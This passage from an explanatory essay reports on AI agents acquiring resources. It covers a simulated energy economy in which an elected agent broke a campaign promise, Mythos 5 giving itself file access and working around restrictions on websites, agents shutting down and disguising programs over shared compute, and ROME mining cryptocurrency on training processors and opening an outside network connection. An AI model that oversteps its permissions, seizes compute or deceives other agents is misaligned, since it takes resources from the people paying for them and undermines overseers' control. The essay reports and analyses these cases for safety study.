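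The agents could benefit at one another's expense only through the elections, because the environment gave them no way to rob one another. In half the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, while in the other half the system assigned them at random. Leaders with this power gave themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequally distributed. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won, and gave all three puzzles to other agents. It later admitted breaking the promise. But leaders also left fewer puzzles unassigned than the random system did, and the longest periods an agent went without work were shorter.

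Zhang and Shang varied the conditions to test how much their setup had prompted these results. Most agents had an instruction to survive. In four worlds without it, agents rescued one another about as often as in matched worlds, with 14 rescues compared with 12. In four other worlds, where agents kept running even without energy, transfers fell from 41 to one, although agents still competed for puzzles and promised one another access to them. Nearly all of the fall came from the two GPT worlds, and no agent in these four worlds needed help.

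In a separate world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. They still had energy to share when they reached a fixed limit on model calls and stopped. Being able to transfer energy was not enough by itself to produce an economy, though this was only one world.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI working for its own upkeep. Still, the researchers created the need for energy and gave the agents ways to earn, give and vote. The agents had also learned from human writing, which includes many examples of loans, favours and broken campaign promises. To find out whether agents short of energy prefer trade to theft, researchers would have to let them steal and vary their chances of getting caught.

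### Computing power used without permission

Agents have sometimes found ways to take things outside such experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports on automated monitoring of the company's internal use of Mythos 5. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, the model got round a restriction to achieve some version of what the user wanted. In one test, it lacked permission to edit the files it needed for its assigned task, so it arranged to give itself access and explained this in its final message.

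Anthropic described similar behaviour on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in its October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's o1 got round an obstacle in a similar way. An agent that works around obstacles can be dangerous even if it doesn't want to keep anything it takes.

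Mythos 5 agents also fought over shared computing resources. Anthropic had given them mathematics problems, and a fault in the setup made some of them share files and a limit on how often they could use a service. Many agents shut down each other's programs and tried to protect their own, for instance by disguising them. This behaviour, which Anthropic observed in only one setup, is a small real example of the conflict that Omohundro's theory predicts, since an agent cannot finish its work if another agent stops it. But the agents were protecting their ability to solve the assigned problems, and Anthropic found no sign of unexpected coherent goals in several hundred thousand records from the model's training.

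In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects such encounters to become more common as agents take on more work in shared software projects and markets. Separate accounts and clear limits on each agent's share of compute would remove the cause of this conflict, but they wouldn't stop an agent that could get around the limits.

The clearest case of an agent diverting computing power involved ROME, which was trained to write and run software. It used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and on another occasion it opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud's network. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that the company's security software flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but when they compared the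 times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code.

Nobody had asked for either action, and the assigned tasks required neither, so the mining is harder than the other cases to explain as excessive effort on a user's behalf. Whatever led the agent to do it, it took computing power from the people paying for it and used it to produce something of value, which fits the definition of seizure.

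It's less clear that ROME wanted the cryptocurrency. The developers call the incidents side effects of training that rewards success at tasks. The agent might have been trying out commands, or repeating something common in its training text, since people often use other people's servers for mining. The paper reports no amount, recipient or attempt to spend the proceeds. If ROME had kept the cryptocurrency and used it to rent more chips, that would have been much stronger evidence that it was gathering resources for itself. The developers responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to its training.
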